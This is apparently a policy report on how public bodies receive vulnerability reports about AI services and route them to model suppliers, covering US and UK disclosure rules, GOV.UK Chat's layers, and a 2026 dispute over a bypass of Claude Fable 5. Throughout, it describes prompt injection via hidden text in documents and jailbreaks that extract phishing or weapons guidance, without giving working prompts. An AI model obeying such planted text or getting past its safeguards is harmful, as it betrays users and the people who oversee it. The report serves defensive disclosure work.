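# Vulnerability disclosure for AI services: how public bodies receive reports and pass them to suppliers

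## How public bodies handle vulnerability reports, and what changes with an AI service

A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) is an organisation's public statement of what outsiders may test on its systems, how to report a security flaw and what the person reporting it can expect. Public bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom publish VDPs because outsiders find flaws in government websites whether or not they were invited to look, and someone with nowhere to send a report may give up or post the details online. These policies are mostly written for faulty software, such as a form that leaks data or a badly configured server, and they fit AI services poorly. A government chatbot can give a citizen the wrong tax deadline while all its code runs as written, and the company able to change the chatbot's behaviour may never hear of the mistake. Opinions differ on whether the policies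 should cover only security flaws, ways around a model's safeguards as well, or every kind of harmful behaviour.

### From report to repair

The policies are based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the practice of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing when to make it public. *Understanding CVD*, a guide from the CERT/CC coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out five roles. The finder discovers the flaw and the reporter passes it on, but one person often does both, so "finder" commonly refers to both roles. The supplier (many sources write "vendor") develops or operates the product. The deployer has to apply the repair to systems in use. For an AI service, the deployer is the public body that offers the service to its staff or the public, usually on a supplier's model; this report calls it the deploying body. A coordinator, such as a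 national cyber agency or CERT/CC itself, passes reports between finders and suppliers who cannot reach each other or would rather not deal directly.

Suppose someone notices that a page on a government website lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. This flaw, called cross-site scripting, is one of those most often reported to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*. The finder fills in a web form with the page's address, a description of the flaw and the steps that reproduce it. The receiving body thanks the finder, gives the report a reference number and follows the steps to see whether the flaw is real. It then triages the report, which means deciding whether it is valid, how serious it is and who must act on it. Under the NCSC's model policy, the body commits to replying within five working days and aims to triage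 the report within ten. A team then repairs the flaw, which is standard work for cross-site scripting, and the finder may be invited to test the repair. The report is closed under one of four labels: not applicable (spam, out of scope, or no security vulnerability), duplicate, informative (useful, but nobody will fix it) or remediated.

The parties keep the flaw from the public until publication, for an agreed period called an embargo. If many organisations use the affected product, the flaw normally receives a CVE record on publication, which is a public, numbered entry for one known vulnerability. Each record contains a number in the form CVE-2014-12345, a short description and references to any reports or advisories, as the CVE Program's *About CVE Records* explains. The programme authorises organisations, many of them suppliers, to assign the numbers. A shared number lets different parties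 be confident that they are discussing the same vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*.

CERT/CC also maps the roles onto the phases of the process, and it gives deployers few tasks. They have none while others report, validate and repair the flaw. Their part is to decide which fixes to apply first, read the advisory and apply the fixes. This suits a hospital waiting for a software update, but it works much less well for a deploying body with its name on a chatbot, because the public will send complaints to that body and the process usually brings it in late. If the chatbot is a supplier-operated service, the deploying body also cannot apply the fix, because the chatbot runs on the supplier's systems and only the supplier can change it.

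### What US federal agencies must publish

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) requires federal civilian agencies to have a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) under *BOD 20-01*, a binding directive it issued in September 2020. National security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems are exempt. The directive remains in force. CISA cited it as a current requirement in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for suppliers that it wrote with four other agencies.

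Agencies had 30 days to list a monitored security contact for each of their .gov domains, and 180 days to publish a policy with at least one live public system in scope. From the 270th day they had to add at least one more system every 90 days. After two years everything reachable from the internet had to be in scope, including systems that an agency had put online by accident. The policy must state:

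- which systems outsiders may test, and which methods they may use;
- where to send a report and what to put in it, with a clear statement that reports may be anonymous;
- when the finder can expect an acknowledgement;
- a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows the policy.

An agency also may not restrict testing to vetted researchers or US citizens. It may ask finders to delay publication, but only for a reasonable, limited time, and CISA considers more than 90 days hard to justify. An agency may not submit a report to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the US government decides whether to keep a flaw secret for its own use. Finders would have good reason not to send a report if they suspected it might be used for intelligence.

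CISA recommends that agencies acknowledge a report within three business days, assess it within seven days and resolve it within 90, but agencies set their own targets and face no fixed deadline for repairs. Bryan Ware, a CISA assistant director, explained why in *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)*. He had put the draft out for comment, and several respondents warned that hard deadlines could push an old, minor flaw ahead of a new, critical one, or lead to rushed fixes.

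The directive is harder to apply to systems that suppliers run on an agency's behalf. The two-year rule covers them, but an agency often has no authority to let outsiders test a company's servers, and the directive gives it no power to make a supplier adopt a VDP. If the supplier refuses to allow testing, the agency must leave the system out. As a rule of thumb, CISA suggests imagining a vulnerability in the system and asking "who would be responsible for fixing it?" The system probably belongs in scope if the agency's own developers or operations staff would be responsible, but the agency needs the supplier's permission first if the supplier would be. CISA acknowledges that responsibility may be split, depending on where the vulnerability lies. Even for a system outside the policy, the agency must have some way to relay security questions to the provider.

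CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* turns these rules into wording that agencies can copy. Anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy has the agency's authorisation. If a third party takes legal action anyway, the agency promises to make that authorisation known. Finders may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it, and must stop as soon as they meet sensitive data. Services that the policy does not list, "such as any connected services", are out of scope. Finders should report flaws in suppliers' systems directly to the supplier, "according to their disclosure policy (if any)".

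This wording leaves a finder unsure whether they may test a chatbot. A new assistant on an agency's .gov website should be in scope from its launch, provided that the suppliers involved have agreed to testing. But the model behind it, which the website reaches through a supplier's interface, looks very much like a connected service and so may be out of scope. A single typed question passes through both. The template also rules out social engineering and "any other non-technical vulnerability testing". CISA's examples, such as phishing, involve tricking people, but persuading a model in plain English to ignore its instructions could also count as non-technical.

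### Receiving, coordinating and passing on

An agency with a VDP receives reports about its own systems. Some public bodies also handle reports about other people's products, in quite different ways.

CISA acts as a coordinator. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* has five steps:

1. *Collection.* CISA gathers reports from finders, public sources and its own analysts, makes a first check that the flaw is present, looks for duplicates and catalogues the report.
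2. *Analysis.* Its analysts and the supplier work out the technical problem and the risk.
3. *Mitigation coordination.* CISA keeps working with the supplier while the supplier develops a patch or another remedy.
4. *Application of mitigation.* Where it can, CISA arranges time for users to obtain, test and apply the remedy before the flaw becomes public.
5. *Disclosure.* CISA, the supplier and the finder aim to publish simultaneously.

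If the supplier does not respond, or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tried to make contact, whether or not a patch is available. BOD 20-01 requires federal agencies to tell CISA immediately about any credible report of a new flaw in commercial software or services that is likely to affect other organisations, and CISA will help an agency that has no contact at the supplier. CISA will also intervene on behalf of a finder whom an agency has ignored. Ware described this as a backstop, since agencies run their own systems and CISA does not.

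New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers a more limited service. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* describes the centre as a "conduit of information only". The centre wants finders to approach the supplier first, but accepts reports from those who could not reach the supplier or prefer not to try. It makes reasonable efforts to pass the information on, then leaves the finder and supplier to manage the disclosure. If the finder wants to stay anonymous, the centre may continue to relay messages. It does not verify or analyse reports, offers no safe harbour, and may decline a report depending on the severity of the flaw and the centre's resources. However, it may also publish a vulnerability 45 days after notifying the supplier, whether or not a patch exists. The policy does not require the supplier to have been slow to respond.

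A body that passes vulnerability reports to suppliers is useful once somebody has worked out whose product is at fault. This is seldom hard with an ordinary website, but with an AI assistant it can be most of the work of handling a report.

### The layers of a government AI assistant

A typical government assistant has five layers. The agency's website or app takes the question, and the agency's written instructions (the "system prompt") set out how the model should behave. A document store holds the material the model should use to answer. An integrator's software connects the parts by searching the store, passing the results to the model and checking the model's output. The model is a large language model trained by a supplier. A cloud host runs all or most of this on its machines.

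GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, is an example of how the parts work together. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, describes how the system handles a question. A pattern check first rejects questions containing details such as an email address or card number. A language model then sorts the question by type. The software searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages, and passes the closest matches to the model, which uses them to write an answer. A language model then checks the answer's tone and quality, and whether it gives advice. Finally, the user sees the answer with links to the pages it is based on. In May 2026 the Government Digital Service began opening the assistant to all users of the GOV.UK app.

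The Department for Business and Trade built its webchat for exporters and other businesses differently, on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a platform for assembling chatbots with little code. The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT: AI Chatbot*, a record from July 2026, lists what the department's team controls. The two assistants compare like this:

| Layer | GOV.UK Chat | Business and Trade webchat |
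|---|---|---|
| Website or app, and instructions | Government Digital Service teams can change both | The department can change its website, instructions and topics; Microsoft adds system instructions of its own |
| Document store | The Chat team filters and indexes published GOV.UK pages | The department chooses the web addresses; the search relies on Microsoft's Bing index |
| Integrator's software | The Chat team's own code | Microsoft's platform |
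| Model | Anthropic's Claude; the team chooses the version but does not train it | OpenAI's GPT-5 at launch; the department can select another model on the platform but does not train it |
| Cloud host | Amazon Web Services; the team manages its own account | Microsoft stores the transcripts, in an area that the department controls |

GOV.UK Chat could tell someone the wrong thing about a benefit for several reasons. The published page may be out of date, in which case its publisher has to correct it. The search may have picked the wrong passage, or the instructions may have been unclear, and the Chat team can deal with either. Or the model may have misread a correct passage. The team can then change the instructions or move to another model, but only Anthropic can change the model itself. In all four cases the finder sees only a wrong answer, so nobody can answer CISA's question about who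 would be responsible for the fix until someone with access to the system has diagnosed the fault.

The layers also overlap. GOV.UK Chat's safety checks belong to the government team, but a language model does part of the checking, so a new model version could change both the checks and the answers. Both teams say they watch for changes in the models they use.

Public information does not always show clearly who is involved. The Business and Trade record gives "No" under third-party involvement, although its technical section names Microsoft's platform and GPT-5. "Involvement" may have a narrower meaning on the form, such as outside help with development, but a finder who read only that line would not look for anyone outside the department. Routes for reports can also vary within government. According to *Support GOV.UK Chat*, in GOV.UK's developer documentation, a team outside the main GOV.UK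 programme builds and maintains the assistant, so some escalation routes differ from those of other GOV.UK applications.

Fixing a reported fault is also different with an AI service. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that the developers cannot make ad-hoc fixes for particular questions, because the assistant covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement has to work across all of them. A web team can close a cross-site scripting report by correcting one page, whereas the Chat team can add a report of a wrong answer to the evidence for a general change, and must then check that the change has not made other answers worse.

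### Four kinds of report

A body that deploys an AI service receives four kinds of reports about it, which differ in what went wrong and whether anyone intended it.

| Kind of report | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security flaw | A weakness in the code, settings or access controls around the model | One logged-in user can open another user's saved conversations |
| Prompt injection | Text, often hidden in a document or web page, that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions | Hidden text in a planning application makes a council's assistant leave the objections out of its summary |
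| Safeguard bypass, or jailbreak | A way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent | A user gets a benefits chatbot to write a phishing email |
| Faulty output | A false, biased or harmful answer that needs no attacker | An assistant gives the wrong tax deadline in reply to a plain question |

The broadest term, AI flaw, covers all of these. It means any condition or behaviour that violates a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not an attacker is involved. Bugs that AI systems find in ordinary software are a separate matter for efforts such as Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse for software flaws described in SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

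Prompt injection and safeguard bypass are easy to confuse, and a single attack can involve both. They usually differ in who the attacker is. In a safeguard bypass, the user tries to make the model do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim, having asked the assistant to read material in which someone else planted instructions.

The Government Digital Service's record for its GOV.UK Chat assistant lists jailbreaking and inaccurate answers as risks. According to the record, tests with the UK's AI Security Institute found the system resilient overall but could not guarantee that every jailbreak attempt would fail. People are therefore likely to report both jailbreaks and inaccurate answers, even when nobody has made a coding error.

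CISA defines a vulnerability, using a definition from the US standards agency NIST, as a weakness in a system, its procedures, controls or implementation "that could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". A flaw that lets the wrong user open saved conversations clearly meets this definition. The wrong tax deadline is much harder to classify, and a triage team using the UK NCSC's four labels could properly close that report as not applicable because it describes no security vulnerability. The assistant would then keep giving the wrong date until someone forwarded the report to the people responsible for its answers.

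## The view that disclosure policies should cover security flaws only

Supporters of a narrow policy would also close the report about the tax deadline, as long as someone forwarded it to the people responsible for the answers. They define a vulnerability as a flaw that damages confidentiality (only the right people can read information), integrity (nobody can change data or how the system behaves without permission) or availability (the service keeps running). A plain mistake about a deadline damages none of these, since nobody has broken in, tampered with anything or taken the service down.

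Much of the case for this view is practical. A security analyst can reproduce a cross-site scripting flaw and check that the repair worked. If the report is about a wrong answer on a benefit, the same analyst may not get the same answer twice, may not know the benefit rules well enough to spot the mistake, and cannot retrain the model. While the analyst works on it, a report that strangers can open saved conversations may be waiting in the same queue. Public bodies also wrote these policies to protect information. The US General Services Administration's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* refers to the agency's duty to protect the public's information from unwarranted disclosure, and an AI service that gives someone the wrong deadline has not disclosed any of that information.

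The volume of reports is another argument for limiting policies to security flaws. Trendall reported in *Cabinet Office signs up cyber security firm to assess vulnerabilities* (2024) that the Cabinet Office had awarded a six-figure contract to triage the hundreds of flaws that researchers find on British government websites each year. A public AI assistant could attract that many complaints about its answers in far less time.

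On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software because automated submissions had risen sharply and the vast majority were invalid, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google promised an update in early 2027. The programme's scope was already narrow and the reports concerned ordinary code, so excluding complaints about outputs would not have prevented the increase. But a team that cannot keep up may turn away valid reports along with invalid ones, and a wider scope would add to its workload.

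### Google's case for in-product reporting

Google has kept most content problems out of its reward programmes since October 2023, when it began paying for reports about its generative AI products. Its published rules (Google, 2023) excluded answers that appeared to reproduce copyrighted material, because the products already had a reporting channel for such content. They also excluded harmful uses that other tools already made possible, such as getting a model to answer a dangerous question whose answer was available online.

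In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, two Google employees, Brown and Jaycox (2024), explained why the company had left out jailbreaks as well. They wrote that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who tries it, which makes the harm to others hard to judge. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Finally, any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, in which case Google could never block them all.

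Brown and Jaycox also described trouble with reports that were in scope. Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear video. They could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the model misbehaved about once in a hundred attempts. Even so, about one in six of the more than 140 reports led a product team to take some protective measure, roughly the same rate as in Google's reward programmes as a whole. So reports about AI products can be worth a security team's time when the scope is narrow. We can infer little from this rate about a programme that accepts everything, because Google had already excluded the reports it expected to be hardest.

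In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a separate reward programme and again sent content problems elsewhere. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) argued in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that users should report these problems through the feedback function inside each product. That function records details that Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour, such as the model version and the user's context. The remedy is long-term safety training across the whole model, so a single report may have no repair of its own and no obvious closing date. In a statement that SecurityWeek quoted in *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google added that a reward programme exists to bring in security and abuse reports and reward them promptly, which makes it a poor format for content problems.

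Some of this also applies to government. The developers of GOV.UK Chat cannot make ad-hoc fixes for single questions either, so a report of a wrong answer is more useful to them as evidence for a general change than as a fault to fix by a deadline. The point about duplicates matters less, because many public bodies pay nothing for reports and do not have to decide who reported a problem first.

The larger difference is that Google owns the product, the feedback button and the model, so the details of a user's report go to a company that can retrain the model. Details reported through the feedback button on a council's assistant may go only to the council or its integrator. In-product reporting works as Google describes only if the deploying body collects the same details and has a contact at the supplier to send them to.

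### How Microsoft rates AI flaws

Microsoft took a similar position in 2023, when it extended its "bug bar", the scale it uses to judge the severity of reported flaws, to AI systems. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* required finders to show that a deliberate change to a valid input consistently produced wrong outputs and had a security impact. A flaw was out of scope if only the attacker saw the manipulated answer. It became more serious if other users saw the answer or if someone used it to make a decision about them. Microsoft asked finders to send out-of-scope problems to the affected product's feedback channel, like other non-security bugs.

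The current version, *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, still rates prompt injection by its consequences. Microsoft rates it "Critical" if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything, and "Important" if the victim has to click on something. In 2023 Microsoft listed extracting a system prompt among its new types of vulnerability, but it now states that this is not a vulnerability.

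The bigger change is a second list, which covers content. It includes hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, unequal treatment of demographic groups, and information about chemical or biological weapons that is not readily available to the public. Microsoft classes each report as in or out of scope for investigation but gives it no severity rating. Its decision depends partly on how detailed the model's response was and whether the information was easy to find elsewhere. Microsoft says it welcomes reports about safety and harm to society. The only reports it says its security response centre cannot accept are those about sexual material involving children, which it directs to other channels.

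This arrangement weakens the claim that a wider scope must cause urgent reports to be overlooked. A company can accept both security and content reports and keep the content reports out of its severity ranking, although Microsoft gives no figures on how well this works. The second list is also narrower than it looks. It includes false information when someone created the content "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", which seems to exclude an assistant's mistake about a tax deadline. A biased answer might be in scope under fairness.

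The Department for Business and Trade's webchat runs on Microsoft's platform. If the department forwarded a report of a flaw in that platform, Microsoft might use this classification to decide how urgently to act.

### The July 2026 guide

CISA's July 2026 guide is the most recent joint advice from national agencies on how suppliers should handle reports. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA), Japan's coordination centre JPCERT/CC, and the national cyber security centres of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The guide is for software manufacturers and online service providers, a group that includes companies selling access to AI models. But it defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration, and it does not discuss AI models or their outputs. NSA (2026) wrote in its announcement that suppliers should adapt the practices to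 emerging technologies, but it did not name any.

The agencies advise suppliers to set the widest possible scope for testing. Attackers ignore arbitrary boundaries, such as a list of permitted internet addresses, so the agencies see no reason to hold researchers to them. This advice covers where and how people may test but not which kinds of harm they may report, so it gives little help to someone who wants a policy to cover biased answers.

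The agencies suggest that a supplier may prohibit "repeatedly accessing the system", which would be awkward for AI services. They were probably thinking of someone who gets into a system and keeps going back, but a finder may have to send a chatbot the same question a hundred times to show that it sometimes gives a dangerous answer. A supplier that copied the phrase into its policy without explanation could discourage finders from gathering the evidence that its staff need.

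The guide recommends a dedicated way of responding to finders within a set time, such as two to three business days. It also recommends keeping vulnerability reports apart from customer support, where staff may overlook, undervalue or accidentally disclose them. Reports of attacks that show up in a model's answers face the same risks if finders send them through a product's feedback button, which is much closer to customer support than to a security team. Giving security reports their own route and staff therefore supports the narrow view less than it first appears to.

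Suppliers can also use an intermediary, such as CISA or another national response team, to supplement or replace their own programme. An intermediary can be the finder's main contact, assess the flaw and assign a CVE number. The agencies consider intermediaries especially useful in cases with many parties, and a flaw in a government assistant can easily involve an agency, an integrator, a model supplier and a cloud host. The guide directs US organisations to CISA to report a vulnerability, Japanese ones to JPCERT/CC and Dutch ones to a web form run by their national centre. It directs UK organisations to a service for reporting incidents and to the NCSC website for further advice.

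### What current government policies accept

Public bodies' policies show how the narrow view works in practice. CISA has a *Vulnerability disclosure policy* for get.gov, its site for registering .gov domains, and the UK's NCSC has one for its own website. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Vulnerability disclosure policy*, last updated in December 2019, covers the ministry's own products and services. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP)* (2025) from New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) sets rules for policies across government. None of the four mentions AI, and they differ in how they treat suppliers' systems.

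| Document | What finders may report | Flaws in suppliers' systems |
|---|---|---|
| *Vulnerability disclosure policy*, get.gov (US) | Real or potential security issues in the listed services | Out of scope; the finder should go to the supplier |
| NCSC (UK) | Exploitable flaws in its own web domain | Not covered |
| Ministry of Justice (UK) | Exploitable flaws in its products and services that nobody has already found | The ministry assigns repairs to its own teams or to suppliers |
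| GCSB (New Zealand) | Flaws in the public-facing systems that each agency selects after a risk assessment | The agency can receive the report, but may have to work with the finder to reach the supplier |

If a finder thinks that a chatbot's model is at fault, the get.gov policy therefore sends them to the supplier, whose name they may not know. A New Zealand agency can take the report and help to pass it on. GCSB also requires agencies to commit to dealing with flaws by the deadline in their own policies, which should be no more than 90 days. An agency may be unable to get a supplier to retrain a model in that time. However, GCSB allows agencies to mitigate or manage a flaw instead of patching it, so an agency could switch off the affected feature while it waits.

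The Ministry of Justice lets finders tell another party about a flaw that is directly relevant to it, such as one in a software library, provided they leave out how the flaw affects the ministry. This rule also seems to let a finder tell a model supplier about a general weakness, although the ministry wrote it before today's chatbots existed.

Policies also differ in how they word their bans on tricking people. The get.gov policy keeps the ban on non-technical testing from CISA's template, so the same doubt about chatbots applies. The NCSC and the Ministry of Justice prohibit social engineering against their "staff or infrastructure", and a cautious finder might wonder whether a chatbot counts as infrastructure.

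The usual reporting form can suit an AI assistant badly, as the policy for GOV.UK domains shows. *Report a vulnerability on a GOV.UK domain or subdomain* defines a vulnerability as a technical issue with the GOV.UK website that attackers could use against the site and its users. It asks for the page address, the type of vulnerability and the steps to reproduce it. The public uses GOV.UK Chat through an app, so someone who gets a strange answer has a conversation to report but may have no page address. The form also accepts screenshots, which would be more helpful.

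Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) deals with flaws found in other companies' products. Its *Disclosure Policy* commits the agency to notifying the supplier as soon as practicable and giving it enough information. GovTech then assigns a CVE number if no other authority covers the product, and publishes the record. The process ends in a CVE record, which suits a software bug much better than a model's tendency to give bad advice.

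### Prompt injection falls on both sides

The main objection to the narrow view is that prompt injection is a security flaw that works through a model's outputs. When hidden text in a planning application makes a council's assistant leave objections to the application out of its summary, the attacker has changed the system's behaviour without permission, which damages its integrity. But the planning officer can see only a poor summary, which a model can also produce without an attacker.

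The tests that supporters of the narrow view rely on give different results for prompt injection. It passes the test of harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. It may fail the test of being easy to reproduce, because the model might follow the hidden instructions only some of the time. It may also fail the test of being easy to fix, since removing one malicious document does not stop the next one, and only the supplier can change how the model responds to such text. AI vulnerabilities often exploit the element of chance in a model's behaviour, which makes them harder to classify and fix, according to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025). Cross-site scripting passes all of these tests, so nobody has to choose between them.

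Coverage of Google's 2025 reward programme shows how confusing the boundary can be. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that prompt injections were outside the programme, but TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed prompt injection among the flaws it covered. The reports probably differ because Google excludes prompt injection on its own but accepts attacks that cause particular kinds of harm, whatever technique the attacker used. SecurityWeek's list of accepted attacks includes changing a victim's account and leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, and a prompt injection could do either.

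Supporters of the narrow view can also sort reports by consequence. An injected instruction would then count as a security flaw if it made an assistant email someone's case file to a stranger, but not if it made the assistant reply in rhyme. This rule is sensible, and it explains how a supplier can accept reports of prompt injection while excluding reports of jailbreaks.

The rule is hard to apply because someone must first establish the consequence and the cause. The planning officer does not know that the application contains hidden text. If the council accepts only security flaws through its disclosure policy and sends every complaint about an answer to product feedback, the officer will probably report the bad summary as product feedback. The staff who read the report may adjust the assistant's instructions to produce fuller summaries, and the security team may never learn that an applicant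 used hidden text to instruct the assistant.

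## The view that ways around an AI model's safeguards should be reportable too

Some public bodies and researchers want suppliers to accept reports of safeguard bypasses, or at least of the serious ones, and to handle them much as they handle security flaws, because a bypass can harm people who never used the model. For example, the model might help someone break into a hospital's network. Google left jailbreaks out of its reward programmes partly because a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who tries it. That is a good reason if the result is an offensive poem, but a much weaker one if the output is used to harm other people.

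### What the NCSC and AISI proposed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an official version of this view in September 2025 in *From bugs to bypasses*, a post it wrote with the NCSC. The two bodies started from the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* and considered how much of it would apply to AI safeguards. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they also drew on AISI's experience of judging a contest in which people attacked AI agents. Their principles cover safeguard bypass bounty programmes, which reward finders, and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes, which are closer to an ordinary VDP.

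OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched bounties of this kind, and the NCSC and AISI broadly welcomed them. They hoped that such programmes would keep safeguards fit for purpose after a model's release, and would give security researchers a reason to engage with AI suppliers. But they attached four conditions. Rowe describes the first, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the other three:

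- The supplier should already have mature security management and a working disclosure process. Otherwise it may mishandle the bypasses that people report.
- It should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before it opens the programme.
- It should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, with the help of unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing.

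The NCSC and AISI wrote these conditions for the companies that develop AI systems. A council that has bought an assistant can meet only some of them. It can define a scope and give every conversation an ID that a user can copy into a report, which would improve on a form with a field for a page address. It cannot review the model's safeguards in any depth or repair them.

The two bodies also warned that triaging and managing the reports could carry significant overheads. They asked what incentives participants need, how suppliers should mitigate the weaknesses found, how open the programmes should be, and whether methods from other areas of cyber security would be useful. They did not know how suppliers should work together on an attack that transfers from one model to another, or how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model is in use. The question of severity matters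 to public bodies because the same bypass is far more dangerous in an assistant that can open case files than in one that only answers questions about bin collections.

### Who was already taking reports

As well as advising, AISI looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems under voluntary arrangements, as does its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, both companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A member of the public who finds a bypass by chance has no such arrangement or access, and depends on whatever reporting route the supplier offers.

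Anthropic had offered several bounties. In an early one, it asked researchers to attack safety classifiers that it had not yet deployed publicly. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests or answers. The company wanted universal bypasses, techniques that work across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* also offers a form for universal bypasses that draw out information about biological threats, and directs people reporting ordinary security flaws to a different policy.

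Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading suppliers with any concrete way to report a bypass. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a report of a universal bypass, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He used the address that the company's bounty page gives for problems with its models, and received only an automated response.

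Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tested Google's in-product feedback. They could label an answer as unsafe, but the function did not acknowledge their report or let them describe the method behind the answer. This is a gap in Google's argument, because the most useful thing a finder knows about a serious bypass is how to repeat it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they say that anyone outside the bounties has nowhere to report a bypass involving weapons of mass destruction directly and safely, since Anthropic's form for biological threats was open to the public in January 2026.

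### The Fable 5 report

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cyber security. Before the release, participants in a bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two bypasses that worked on particular tasks but no universal one, according to SC Media.

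Researchers at Amazon then found another bypass. The best evidence of what they reported is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the company studied the report with Amazon and the government. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass was genuine but minor and had exposed only routine defensive work.

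Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denied that the report described a bypass. The code in the tests contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted, and in her view the model had done what defenders need it to do. Anthropic stood to benefit from a low rating, and it chose Moussouris as a reader. Still, Anthropic's comparison with other models is the kind of evidence a triage team would want, and government officials published nothing similar to support their view that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities.

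How the finding reached the government is less certain. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, as coordinated disclosure requires. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that Amazon shared the report with officials that night, and that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

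These details come from unnamed sources. Anthropic has confirmed that the government learned of the Amazon report before acting, but not who passed it on. Amazon would not discuss the matter, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the bypass came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, a description that fits Amazon but does not name it. Nobody describes a role for CISA or any other coordinator. If the press accounts are right, an investor in the supplier gave the report to a cabinet member by telephone, with no agreed severity rating and no embargo.

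A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern Time on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21pm Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10pm. Its other models stayed available. A public body outside the United States that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost it that night because of a report it had probably never heard of.

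The two sides disagree about what came before the order. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, but it had no written explanation of why the government thought the finding was dangerous. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the bypass instead of dismissing it as isolated.

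Outsiders had trouble telling which bypass was at issue. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, had announced "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass of Fable 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the order was believed to relate to that work, but also noted the reports about Amazon. SecurityWeek covered a further claim by a researcher, which Anthropic disputed. 0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, attributed the withdrawal to "one researcher's bypass". CVE numbers prevent this confusion with ordinary software. The unique IDs that the NCSC and AISI recommend could do the same for bypasses if suppliers and governments used them in public.

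Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and the first talks ended without agreement. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

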